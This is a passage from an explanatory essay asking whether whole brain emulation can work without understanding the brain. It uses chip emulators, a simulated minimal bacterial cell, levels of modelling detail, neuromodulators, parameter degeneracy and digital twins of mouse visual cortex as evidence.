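None of these programs simulates every transistor in Pong, so they don't show that transistor-level copying takes little computing power. The 6502 is better evidence, because several people have tried to speed up the same copy. One later attempt, *perfect6502*, is highly optimised but still simulates every transistor. The real chip ran at one to two million cycles per second.

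| Version of the copy | What it simulates | Cycles per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First animated version in a web browser, 2010 | Transistors | About 1 |
| Version in the language C, 2010 | Transistors | About 1,000 |
| Wojtowicz's version in Java, 2015 | Transistors | 3,200 to 3,500 |
| *perfect6502*, on a fast processor from 2020 | Transistors | About 33,000 |
| Peter Monta's version on programmable hardware | Mostly logic gates | About 1,000,000 |

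Copying a chip this way takes an enormous amount of computing power. According to NESdev Wiki, the 2010 version in C ran at a thousandth of the chip's speed, on a computer perhaps two million times faster than the original. By that reckoning, the copy used about two billion times as much computing power as the chip. AprVisual simulates the two main chips of the Nintendo Entertainment System in the same way. Its developers say that it is still hundreds of times slower than the real chips and that better coding won't close the gap.

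Byrnes's general point still holds, but the Super Nintendo is a better example of it than Pong. The 1990 console ran at about 3 MHz, and the programmer who tried to emulate it perfectly had trouble reaching full speed on a PC a thousand times faster. Less faithful emulators had run the same games on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s, usually with patches for particular games. Byrnes guesses that someone who understood the brain's learning algorithms could run them with perhaps a hundredth of the computing power needed to simulate the neurons, though he admits he doesn't justify this figure.

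If speed is the only problem, however, copying without understanding still works in principle and only needs faster hardware. Even that may not be necessary, because a copyist can sometimes simulate the system at a level that takes less computation, without learning what the whole system computes. Monta did this with the 6502 by converting most of the transistor network into logic gates and storage elements and keeping a finer model of voltages for the rest. He loaded the result onto a programmable chip and plugged it into an original Atari console in place of the processor, where it ran Space Invaders at full speed.

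He had to know which small clusters of transistors act as gates to do this, but not what the gates were for or how Space Invaders works. This was possible only because the 6502's designers built it from gates and laid out the transistors accordingly. If brain circuits have no similarly clear level of organization above the neuron, emulators will have to simulate them in detail or work out what they compute.

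### A living cell with 149 unexplained genes

*Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison et al., 2016) describes how biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute looked for the smallest set of genes that would keep a cell alive and growing in the laboratory. They started from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium with about 900 genes, whose genome the institute had already rebuilt from synthetic DNA.

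The researchers first designed a small genome mostly from theory, using what molecular biologists knew about genes and limited experimental data. It didn't produce a living cell. They then relied more on an experiment that needs much less theory. They inserted pieces of DNA into the bacterium's genes at random and watched which of the disrupted cells survived and how well they grew. This showed them which genes to keep, but not why. Their first design had missed a class of genes that a cell can survive without but needs to grow well.

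Three rounds of designing, building and testing produced a living cell called JCVI-syn3.0, with 473 genes. Nobody knew exactly what 149 of them, nearly a third, did. For some of the 149, biologists could name a general role, such as encoding a protein that carries something across the cell's membrane, but not what the protein carried.

This looks like an excellent precedent for copying without understanding. The design based on theory failed, and the one based on keeping whatever seemed to matter succeeded. Later researchers also repaired the cell without fully understanding it. JCVI-syn3.0 grew into irregular shapes, and Pelletier and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic requirements for cell division in a genomically minimal cell*, restored a more normal shape by putting back 19 of the deleted genes. They found that seven of these were responsible. Two were known to be involved in cell division,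 but the exact functions of the other five were unknown.

Hutchison and colleagues synthesized the DNA and put the finished genome into a living cell of a related species, which already had a membrane, enzymes and the machinery for turning genes into proteins. The cell made the products of the 149 unexplained genes, and those products then acted through ordinary chemistry, so the researchers didn't have to make the genes do anything themselves.

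### Simulating the same cell in software

A computer simulation has no living cell to run the genome for it. When Thornburg and colleagues modelled JCVI-syn3A, the repaired version with 493 genes, in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (2022), they had to specify how the cell takes in nutrients, reads its genes, builds proteins, copies its DNA and makes new membrane, with a rate for each reaction. They relied on a map of the cell's metabolism from Breuer and colleagues' *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (2019) and on many measurements of the real cell.

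The model cell takes about as long to double as the real cell does, and the molecules that carry instructions from its genes have realistic lifetimes. Both results follow from the simulated reactions and were not written in directly, as we would expect if the copying argument is right.

The simulated cell can use energy and materials to make proteins from the unexplained genes, but those proteins do nothing in the model because nobody knows which reactions to write for them. Deleting one of these genes from the model would therefore save the simulated cell a little energy, even though the same deletion might kill the living cell.

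In *Bringing the Genetically Minimal Cell to Life on a Computer in 4D*, the same group later simulated the cell in three dimensions through a full cycle of about 100 minutes, including division. The living cell divides with the help of proteins whose role nobody can yet explain, so the group used microscope images of real cells to constrain how the simulated one grows and changes shape. This is a sensible workaround, but it means that they supplied part of the behaviour from observation instead of simulating what causes it.

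A copy in the same material therefore includes mechanisms its makers don't know about, while an emulation in another medium includes only what its builders put in. The copied 6502 is an emulation, and it goes wrong on those 16 unsupported instructions because the on/off rule leaves out the voltages in between. Whole brain emulation also changes the medium, so a simulated brain would lack the effects of any proteins its builders didn't know about, even though a second brain grown from living cells would have them.

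The modellers of the minimal cell lack mainly component knowledge. To simulate a protein, they need only a rule for what it does to the molecules around it, not the reason evolution kept it, though its purpose is often a good clue to the rule. If an experiment on the living cell shows that a gene is essential, the modellers learn that their simulation is missing something, but they still have to find out what to add.

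## Can builders choose what to scan and model without knowing what it does?

No microscope records everything in a brain, so builders have to decide what matters before they start. Electron microscopes mostly miss the brain's chemistry, including each synapse's neurotransmitters and receptors and each neuron's ion channels (protein pores that let current through the membrane), as Zanichelli and colleagues explain. Sandberg and Bostrom gave the example of "silent" synapses, which lack a common type of receptor until activity switches them on. In an electron micrograph they look just like active synapses, so builders who had never heard of them would model them as working connections.

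Builders may be unable to scan a brain again for details they missed. Today's high-resolution methods destroy the brain, and some electron microscopes shave or mill away each layer of tissue after imaging it. Some techniques partly solve this problem. Technicians can keep the slices, then stain and image them again. X-ray microscopes generally leave a tissue sample intact for other methods. In expansion microscopy, technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells until the synapses are visible under a light microscope, and they can label particular proteins. Tavakoli and colleagues used this method on mouse brain tissue to trace neurons, tell types of synapse apart and find electrical junctions between cells. It took them six and a half hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre.

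Builders still have to choose what to label. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment with up to 15 labelled targets, while Sandberg and Bostrom cited a database of about 3,000 proteins associated with human synapses. Many of these proteins probably have nothing to do with signalling, but the builders would have to know which ones.

Omissions are worse when they involve details that differ from person to person. If builders leave out a hormone that affects everyone's brain in much the same way, they can study other brains and add its effects later. But if they fail to record which of Anna's synapses were silent, they can't get that information from anyone else's brain.

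In *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap*, Clow suspected that a database and local update rules might be enough to run a brain. But he thought we "need to know a lot more about how the whole system works" to find out what should go into them.

### Scale separation

Builders can safely leave out fine detail only if scale separation, one of the assumptions behind the copying argument, holds for the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's example of scale separation is a laser, in which huge numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. A few patterns of light, called modes, grow and decay at a much larger scale. The two scales are so far apart that physicists can simulate the modes accurately without simulating any atoms.

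Turbulent fluids are different. Small eddies feed into large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones without simulating the small ones too.

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that whole brain emulation is infeasible unless the brain behaves like the laser on at least one scale. They suggested that modellers might replace the chemistry inside a synapse with a simple rule for how it passes on signals and changes strength, or track the concentrations of chemicals instead of individual molecules. They thought it less likely that modellers could treat small columns of cortex as single units.

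Experimenters can influence an animal's decisions about what it senses by stimulating a single neuron. This shows that a model should include individual neurons, but not that it needs anything smaller, so it isn't evidence against scale separation.

Physicists can work out why the modes don't depend on the details because they have good theories of both atoms and laser light, but neuroscientists have no comparable theory of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of essential variables "a strictly empirical question", to be settled by building models and comparing them with experiments.

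### What each level costs

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a list of possible modelling levels from John Fiala and estimated what it would take to run a human brain in real time at each level. From level 5 down, each level includes what is in the level above it.

| Level | What the model includes | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Modules that process information, as in classic AI | No estimate | No estimate |
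| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | 0.00003 | No estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and changing synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
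| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Where the complexes are in the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | Unknown | Unknown |

They called these numbers "quite debatable". Level 5, for instance, assumes about 10,000 compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain with one to five compartments per neuron would take only about 10¹⁴ operations per second and one or two terabytes of memory. A single modern graphics processor is fast enough for that but doesn't have enough memory. The computing power and memory needed therefore depend heavily on how much of a neuron's shape matters, which is one of the things builders would have to find out.

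The table shows how much more processing power builders need if they want to avoid deciding which details matter. At level 4, they have to decide that a few numbers can stand in for all the chemistry of a synapse. They can put much of that chemistry into the model at level 8, but this takes a billion times as much processing power.

Builders also need to know what the extra parts do. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that up to 35,000 types of protein might be directly involved in neural signalling. A level 7 model would need rules for how the relevant ones affect each other, and biologists don't know most of them. The simulated bacterium had the same problem on a much smaller scale, since proteins from its unexplained genes did nothing in the simulation. Builders could replace most of the biology with basic physics only at about level 10, which would require a computer ten trillion trillion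 times as fast as a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second.

Understanding the parts can greatly reduce the computation a model needs. The standard detailed model of a spiking neuron, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond. Eugene Izhikevich found a simpler model that takes 13 and reproduces at least as many of the firing patterns on his list. To do this, he had to analyse mathematically how the detailed model moves from one state to another, which required understanding how a neuron produces spikes but not what any circuit uses them for.

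Early emulations may therefore need more detail than later ones. Two participants in the Oxford workshop thought builders might have to include some elements of levels 8 and 9 at first, but could run most of the model at levels 4 and 5 once they understood the basics. Clow also guessed level 8, because a protein's shape affects what it does, but he called this a gut instinct.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

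Neuromodulators are the clearest reason to scan and model more than the wiring. *From the connectome to brain function* (Bargmann and Marder, 2013) discusses the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 27 neurons that moves the animal's stomach. The ganglion produces a fast rhythm all the time and a slower one intermittently, and some of its neurons can switch between the two.

Biologists have known the ganglion's wiring for decades, but it doesn't determine what the circuit will do. Neuromodulators can silence or strengthen a connection, or make a neuron fire in bursts instead of steadily. They can affect every neuron and synapse in the ganglion, over seconds to hours. They can also drift from where a neuron releases them, or arrive in the blood, so an electron microscope can't show where they act.

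The same thing happens in vertebrates. Around dawn, certain cells in the retina release dopamine, which closes electrical junctions in the pathway from the rods, the receptors for dim light. This helps switch the eye from night vision to day vision. A modeller who studied the retina only in daylight could get every connection right and still build an eye that can't see in the dark. *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (Marder, 2012) concluded that the connectome provides only "a minimal structure", from which neuromodulators make the working circuits.

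Biologists can map some of these influences without knowing what they are for. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) uses gene activity data to map which of the worm's neurons probably signal to which others through dopamine, serotonin and related chemicals, and some neuropeptides. Most of this signalling happens outside the synaptic wiring. The map provides incomplete component knowledge, because knowing that a cell has a receptor doesn't tell you how the cell will respond.

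In *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017) started from a behaviour, the sequence of movements a developing fly makes to shed its old outer layer. They already knew which chemicals control this sequence. By finding the neurons that respond to those chemicals and testing what those neurons do, they found that the network is organised in layers. In this case, they knew where to look because they knew what the circuit was for.

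The genome also narrows the search. Sandberg and Bostrom cited one count from 2003 of 150 to 200 receptors with unknown chemical partners, at a time when biologists were matching seven or eight a year. A project could work through this list without any theory of the brain, but it might miss unexpected kinds of signal. Biologists had recently found, for example, that worms use protons (hydrogen nuclei) as a signal in the rhythm that controls defecation.

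Several other mechanisms would be easy to miss. Steven Byrnes collected the following ones in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*:

- Slow receptors. When a neurotransmitter binds to an ionotropic receptor, it immediately changes the flow of ions into the cell, which is fairly easy to model. Metabotropic receptors start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell instead. The chain can change how the cell's synapses learn, which genes are active or which chemicals the cell releases, and the effects can last almost any length of time.
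- Taste aversion. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food in future. It doesn't learn this if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely explanation in the insular cortex, a region that processes taste. A new taste starts two chemical changes there after 15 to 30 minutes. One lasts about three hours and the other about eight.
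- Gene activity. Neurons can change their behaviour permanently by changing which genes are active in the nucleus. Byrnes thinks most human learning happens in and around synapses, but he doubts that a model can ignore the nucleus altogether.
- Astrocytes. In the part of the brain that keeps daily time, these non-neuronal cells have genes whose activity rises and falls over the day, and they influence when an animal moves about.
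- Synaptic triads. In the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, some synapses join three neurons instead of two. One of the three sends its output through its dendrites, which normally receive input.

All of these mechanisms could be simulated, but Byrnes argues that a modeller who assumes that neurons add up recent inputs and then spike would have no reason to look for them.

### A cell with an eight-hour memory

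An invented cell shows how a slow mechanism can mislead an experimenter. Normally, it responds to a standard test pulse with 4 spikes. For eight hours after the animal tastes something new, a chemical change raises this to 10. Let h be 1 during those eight hours and 0 at all other times:

spikes = 4 + 6h

The animal tastes a new food at 10:00. An experimenter who doesn't know about h tests the cell four times that day, for ten minutes each time.

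| Start of test | h (hidden from her) | Spikes per pulse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:00 | 0 | 4 |
| 12:00 | 1 | 10 |
| 16:00 | 1 | 10 |
| 19:00 | 0 | 4 |

The cell fires the same number of spikes for every pulse within a test, but not across tests. If she averages the results, she gets 7 spikes, which the cell never produces. She might decide that the cell is noisy and have her model choose 4 or 10 at random for each pulse. The model would produce about the right number of spikes over the four tests, but it would have no memory of the food.

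Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, which only requires errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, wouldn't help here. The builder has mistaken part of the signal for noise, so she would set the limit on errors too high.

She could do even worse by studying the cell in a dish. There it would receive no taste signals, so it would give 4 spikes every time, and her model would be wrong even though her data were completely consistent.

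She could still work out that a slow variable exists without knowing what the cell is for, because the results agree within each test but differ between tests. Finding out what changes it would be harder. She might have to record everything that happened to the animal for at least eight hours before each test, then try the possible causes one by one. If she knew that the cell was in a region that processes taste, she would probably start with food.

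### Does going below the wiring defeat the purpose?

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum uses facts like these to argue against emulation as a shortcut. In *Everything and More*, he points out that drugs can make people fall asleep or hallucinate, probably without changing any connections between neurons, and that hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour, so at least some of the relevant properties must lie below the level of whole neurons. Mandelbaum argues that the further down builders have to go, the more they will need to know and record. If they have to copy every molecule, he thinks emulation will be unfeasible even in the medium to long term.

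Mandelbaum's point is compatible with Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that finer models need less theory. They meant theories of what the brain's larger systems do, while Mandelbaum means the total amount that builders must find out. A model that includes every neuromodulator requires many more facts than a wiring diagram, but it doesn't require an explanation of what any circuit computes.

Mandelbaum's argument weakens the claim that emulation is a quick way around our ignorance, because collecting all those facts might take as long as developing a theory. It doesn't show that emulation requires algorithmic understanding. The argument is strongest against people who think the connectome is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom weren't among them, since they wrote that modelling all the interactions of neuromodulators was "probably crucial".

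Mandelbaum also points out that, on some theories, consciousness depends on the biology of neurons. A software copy might then lack experience however much detail it included. That would matter to anyone hoping to survive as an upload, but it wouldn't stop the copy from reproducing the brain's activity.

### Are there fewer kinds of parts than functions?

Byrnes uses N for the number of different parts to measure and M for the number of functional components to understand. He suspects that the brain has about as many odd kinds of parts as kinds of circuits, and he thinks N is large because of parts like the synaptic triad.

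He bases his limit of a few thousand for M on the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins. M doesn't include the contents of a person's memory, because those come from experience and the builders could copy them as data.

The number of genes is only a loose limit, because genes work in combination. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that cells can assemble ion channels from different pieces and modify them afterwards, so there can be at least ten times as many varieties of channel as genes for them. Different combinations of the same genes might also give circuits different functions. The limit applies to both N and M, since the same genes have to specify the parts. It therefore suggests that understanding the brain's functions is a finite job, but not that N and M are about equal.

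N also depends on how much variation builders can ignore. In a reply to Clow, the commenter Pore G wrote that proteins obviously matter, and the real question is whether modellers can treat all the neurons in a class as one type and still predict how one brain differs from another. If they can, N might be in the hundreds. If small differences between neurons of the same type carry part of a person's memory or character, builders will have to measure those differences too.

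Even if N and M were equal, measuring a part might be much easier or much harder than understanding a function. Byrnes finds it fairly easy to work out what brain circuits are for, though he admits he might be deluded. Measuring neurons is not easy. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, told Open Philanthropy that there was no reliable way to measure how a neuron responds to a realistic pattern of synaptic input (*A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019*).

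Simple models can predict very accurately how a neuron fires when an experimenter injects current into its cell body. But that experiment doesn't show what the dendrites do with signals from thousands of synapses. Experimenters can use a laser to activate individual synapses in a chosen order, but not all at the same moment. The method also works only for excitatory synapses, and nobody knows the natural pattern of activation.

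### How much detail could be dispensable?

Brains can survive a lot of disruption, so builders may be able to leave out a lot of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that people have recovered from comas and from temporary loss of brain activity during near-drowning in cold water. Builders therefore probably don't need to capture the exact pattern of firing at the moment of the scan. The copy might forget what happened just before the scan but should otherwise be able to start again.

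Builders may also be able to leave out some detail because synapses are noisy. De Schutter said that only about 20% of spikes make a synapse in the brain release neurotransmitter. If these failures are random, a model needs only the right probability of release, not the chemistry behind each one. He considered it an open question whether a simple random rule would work or whether the brain controls the failures in a more complex way.

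Hanson's evidence from drugs may show that a model can get some concentrations slightly wrong. It also shows that builders can't leave out the chemistry these drugs act on, because many of them change mood, memory or consciousness at very small doses.

Evolution also tends to give several parts overlapping functions. De Schutter explained that if every part had a unique job, a single mutation could make the whole system fail. This overlap may help builders simplify their models. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that about 200 chemicals are involved in synaptic plasticity, but that many of them may be different ways of doing a few basic jobs, such as starting a change in synaptic strength and maintaining it. A model might need only those few jobs, but modellers would have to understand what they are to simplify it that way.

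Overlap also makes it easier to leave out something the model needs. Suppose either of two chemicals is enough to keep a synapse strong. An experimenter who removes either one alone will see no effect. If she concludes that neither matters and leaves both out of her model, its synapses will weaken. She could avoid this by testing pairs, but 1,000 mechanisms form 499,500 pairs, and some functions may have three or more backups, which pair tests would miss.

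De Schutter concluded that scientists can't yet set any limit on how much biological detail matters. He thought it best to work out what the brain's mechanisms do before simplifying them, and he called simplifying first "a dangerous game".

### Is screening a form of understanding?

Builders could instead find out by experiment which details matter. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed starting with a "gold standard" model of a small system, at the highest resolution possible, and removing detail until its behaviour noticeably changes. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a similar "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would collect wiring, molecular data and activity recordings from each individual worm, young zebrafish or fly, then use models to test which details are needed.

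This plan is sensible but has limits. The detailed model has to work before anyone can learn much by simplifying it, and nobody has one that reproduces all of an animal's behaviour. Results from small animals also won't cover everything in a human brain. Flies have no thalamus, for instance, so nobody can use them to test how much the thalamus's triads matter.

Experimenters can screen components without knowing how a circuit works. An experimenter can block a receptor, see that the animal no longer sleeps normally and add the receptor to her list of what to model, even if she has no idea how the brain produces sleep. This requires component knowledge and some knowledge of what the animal does.

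However, she has to know what to watch and for how long. To find out whether the clocks in astrocytes matter, she has to know that animals have daily rhythms and watch the animals for more than a day. Byrnes suggests a harder case. He thinks people find it easier to recall and use an idea they were thinking about three hours ago than one they last thought about yesterday, and that this may matter for doing science. A model could lack the mechanism behind this and still pass any test that lasted only a few minutes.

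So screening requires much less than an understanding of the brain's algorithms, but more than a list of its parts. Builders need a good account of what the brain can do, including things nobody has thought to test, and at least a rough idea of which parts contribute to which abilities. A theory of the circuits would make the search much shorter, but builders could discover which parts matter for any particular ability without knowing how those parts produce it.

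If builders make a mistake with a worm or fly, they can scan another one. With a person, they would have to finish enough of the screening before the scan to know which individual details to record, or preserve the tissue so that they could later record what they missed.

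## Can missing parameters and rules be learned from data instead of understood?

A running model needs update rules and parameters, such as the strength of each synapse, that a brain scan doesn't directly show. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, estimates that a detailed model of a single neuron can easily have 50,000 free parameters. At that rate, a model of a human brain would need about four quadrillion parameters.

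There are too many parameters to derive from theory or measure one at a time, but machine learning might find them. A program can adjust a model's parameters until the output matches the data, and nobody has to know why the final settings work. Builders could use this method to estimate parameters from the scan, to fit them to recordings of living neurons, or to train an artificial network that imitates the brain without copying its parts.

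### Reading a synapse's strength from its size

Holler and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence that a scan contains some of the missing parameters. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, they measured the electrical effect of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the tissue with an electron microscope. They found that a synapse's strength is proportional to its size, as neuroscientists had long assumed. Someone building an emulation could therefore estimate a synapse's strength from a scan without knowing what the synapse does for the animal.

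However, a single number doesn't fully describe how a synapse behaves. Synapses release neurotransmitter in small packets from places called release sites, and Holler and colleagues found at least 2.7 of these per synapse on average. The average response to a spike depends on the number of sites, N, the probability p that each site releases a packet, and the effect q of one packet:

average response = N × p × q

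Two hypothetical synapses have the same average response to a single spike. Three spikes arrive too quickly for a site that has released its packet to reload.

| | Synapse X | Synapse Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release sites (N) | 2 | 5 |
| Chance of release per site (p) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Effect of one packet (q) | 1 | 1 |
| Average response to first spike | 1 | 1 |
| Average response to second spike | 0.5 | 0.8 |
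| Average response to third spike | 0.25 | 0.64 |

X mostly signals that a burst has started, while Y keeps signalling throughout. A modeller who knew only their average strength would treat them as identical.

Size might also help with some of these finer details. *Variability in the Munc13-1 content of excitatory release sites* describes work by Pulido and colleagues, who studied simple inhibitory synapses with one to six release sites and concluded that the number of sites rises in proportion to the synapse's area. Size may show how strong a synapse is now, but it doesn't give the rule by which the synapse will strengthen or weaken.

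Researchers can also know a circuit's wiring, and whether each connection excites or inhibits, without knowing how the circuit works. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes quotes an example from the book *The Idea of the Brain*, though he hadn't checked it himself. In 2017, researchers mapped a motion-detecting circuit in the fly, including which synapses excite and which inhibit. According to the book, the map didn't settle which of two rival models of how animals detect motion was right.

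### Learning from small brains

Zanichelli and colleagues want to train a program to predict function from structure, using data from their "detail-first" studies of worms, young zebrafish and flies. Researchers would also stimulate chosen neurons in these animals to see how the others respond. Later, they could scan a mouse or human brain and use the program to fill in parameters that nobody can measure directly.

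The plan makes sense because dead tissue is much easier to study than a living brain. Technicians can take years to image preserved tissue, but a recording has to capture events lasting milliseconds in a living, preferably moving animal. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, usually at 30 frames per second or less. For mice the figure is 1 or 2%.

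Schons compares the plan to training Whisper, a speech recognition program that learned from 680,000 hours of audio paired with text. He suggests recording two cubes of brain in each animal, each one cubic millimetre, for about ten hours at 200 frames per second or more, and then scanning both. One cube would come from a short list of regions that researchers sample repeatedly to compare individuals. The other would come from a different part of the brain each time.

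He doesn't know whether a prototype would need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mm³-hours of recording (the volume recorded multiplied by the recording time). At ten hours per cube, that would be 10, 100 or 1,000 cubes. He thinks the cost might fall to between $0.5 million and $5 million per cube, so the total could be from $5 million to $5 billion. The first such cube, which the MICrONS project took from mouse visual cortex, cost about $100 million.

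Some evidence suggests that there are patterns a program could learn. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used the MICrONS data to show that excitatory neurons with similar responses to natural videos tend to be connected, even across layers and visual areas. But this is a tendency among many neurons, and an emulation needs suitable values for each one.

Schons calls the approach "speculative and unproven". Neurons can extend for several millimetres, so many of the signals entering a cube would come from unrecorded cells outside it. He also says it's unclear whether a program trained on some individuals, regions or species would work on others. Researchers could at least test the program fairly on the small animals, by withholding some of the recordings and checking how well it predicted them.

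If the plan worked, builders could look up the right parameters for a synapse from its shape and proteins, but they might have no idea why those parameters were right. They would know even less about what the circuit computes.

### Many settings can fit the same recording

When builders can record neurons directly, they can fit the model to the recordings. The three-neuron circuit described earlier shows what can go wrong. Neuron A receives a constant input of 1.5, which drops by 1 whenever C fires, and A fires if the result is at least 1. Suppose a builder knows the wiring and the thresholds and has recorded all three neurons, but doesn't know the size of A's constant input or how much C subtracts from it.

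She can tell from the rhythm that A's input is at least 1 when C is silent and below 1 when C fires. But a constant input of 1.1 and a loss of 0.2 would produce the same rhythm. Suppose she chooses those values, and later a new signal adds 0.3 to A's input.

| | Original circuit | Fitted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant input to A | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Loss when C fires | 1 | 0.2 |
| A's input while C fires | 0.5, so A is silent | 0.9, so A is silent |
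| The same, with the new signal | 0.8, so A is silent | 1.2, so A fires |

The original circuit keeps cycling, but in the fitted model all three neurons end up firing continuously. The builder couldn't have discovered her mistake by recording the usual rhythm for longer.

Many different parameter settings can produce the same circuit behaviour, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. The classic example is the stomatogastric ganglion, the crab's stomach circuit. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of its fast rhythm, varying synapse strengths and neuron properties. They found that very different settings could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms.

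Copying is easier in one way when many settings produce a working circuit, because builders don't have to find a single perfect one. Prinz, Bucher and Marder suggested that healthy animals of the same species may differ a great deal in these settings.

But degeneracy makes it harder to copy a particular animal. Two settings that produce the same activity today might respond differently to a hormone or an injury, or change differently as the animal learns. Combining measurements from several animals can also fail. Suppose one animal has the original circuit's values and another has the fitted model's, and both have a normal rhythm. A builder who takes the constant input of 1.5 from the first and the loss of 0.2 from the second gets a circuit in which A's input never falls below 1.3, so A never stops firing. This is a problem for Schons's expectation that the first emulations will use pooled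 data.

### How much would builders have to record?

The builder could have caught her mistake by adding 0.3 to A's input herself. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend such experiments because passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters. Researchers can genetically alter neurons so that light switches them on or off, a technique called optogenetics. They could use it to measure an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others.

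An experimenter could stimulate each neuron in turn in a worm with 302 neurons. Doing the same in a mouse with 70 million neurons would take more than two years at one neuron per second, without any repeats. The experimenter would also need to record all the other neurons each time, which nobody can do.

A researcher who has the connectome may not need to record every neuron. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar tested this with artificial networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). One network, the "teacher", stood in for a brain. They gave a second network, the "student", the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, then trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity.

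The wiring alone was often not enough to reproduce the teacher's activity, because a student with the same wiring could perform the same task while its neurons behaved differently. When Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also fitted the student to recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its activity matched the teacher's in the unrecorded neurons too. How many neurons they needed to record depended mainly on the number of independent patterns in the activity, rather than on the size of the network. They could also work out which neurons would be most useful to record.

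This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to copy a large brain, because recordings will probably never cover more than a small part of one. Researchers have even fitted models with a fly's wiring without any recordings, by training them on a visual task. But Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student networks had the complete wiring and the right kind of equations. If a brain's activity depends on a hormone that the equations leave out, builders can't reproduce the hormone's effect just by adjusting the other parameters. Their best fit may still match the recordings but fail under other conditions. A brain in everyday life also produces many more patterns of activity than a network doing one task, so builders would have to record more neurons under more conditions.

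### The digital twin of a mouse's visual cortex

Another approach is to ignore the wiring and train an artificial network, called a digital twin, to predict what the neurons will do. Wang, Fahey and colleagues built one of mouse visual cortex using recordings of about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice watching videos (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025).

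Their network has four parts:

- The perspective module uses eye tracking to work out what the mouse could see from its position.
- The modulation module takes in the mouse's running and pupil size, which reflect how alert it is.
- The core turns all of this into a large set of visual features that change over time.
- The readout combines the features at one location to predict the activity of each neuron.

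Wang and colleagues trained a shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from around 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the other three parts to new mice. They scored the model on videos left out of the training, by calculating the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. They divided this by the highest correlation a perfect model could reach given the noise in the recordings, so a perfect model would score 1.

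In one test, networks with the shared core reached a median score above 0.65 for all four new mice with less than 30 minutes of recordings. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour.

Wang and colleagues also tested the twins on kinds of image absent from all the training data, including still photographs, flashing dots, moving dots and drifting striped patches. Twins that used the shared core scored above 0.55 on the striped patches with only 16 minutes of ordinary video from a new mouse. Networks trained from scratch again needed more than an hour to do as well. The shared core had evidently captured something about how mouse visual cortex responds that extends beyond the videos and animals in its training.

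The team then made twins for the mouse whose cortex the MICrONS project scanned. Its 14 recording sessions averaged 42 minutes of training data each. Median scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across sessions, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 without the shared core. Squaring these correlations gives roughly the share of predictable variation the twins captured in a typical neuron, which was between a third and three-fifths.

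Scientists can keep showing new images to the twins after the mouse has died and its brain has been sliced. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes how researchers used a twin this way to extract properties of the scanned neurons.

The twins needed very little theory of vision. When Wang and colleagues removed the perspective or modulation module, accuracy fell by only 2 or 3%. They attributed most of the twins' improvement over earlier models to the larger amount of data.

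But a digital twin is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because its neurons don't affect one another. Each one is a separate prediction from the shared core, so deleting one leaves the others unchanged, whereas silencing a neuron in the mouse could change the activity of every cell it connects to. The twin also can't form memories, because its parameters are fixed after training. According to Schons, the MICrONS project recorded only 6 to 10 frames per second, too few to show the timing of individual spikes.

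### Imitating a whole animal

Some people want to do the same for an entire animal, and eventually a person. A commenter on Byrnes's article described a plan called "lo-fi uploading", which a group had discussed at a workshop on emulation. Researchers would fill a mouse enclosure with cameras and sensors and build a detailed simulation of the enclosure. They would then train an artificial network to control a simulated mouse until it behaved like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first network's parameters from brain scans.

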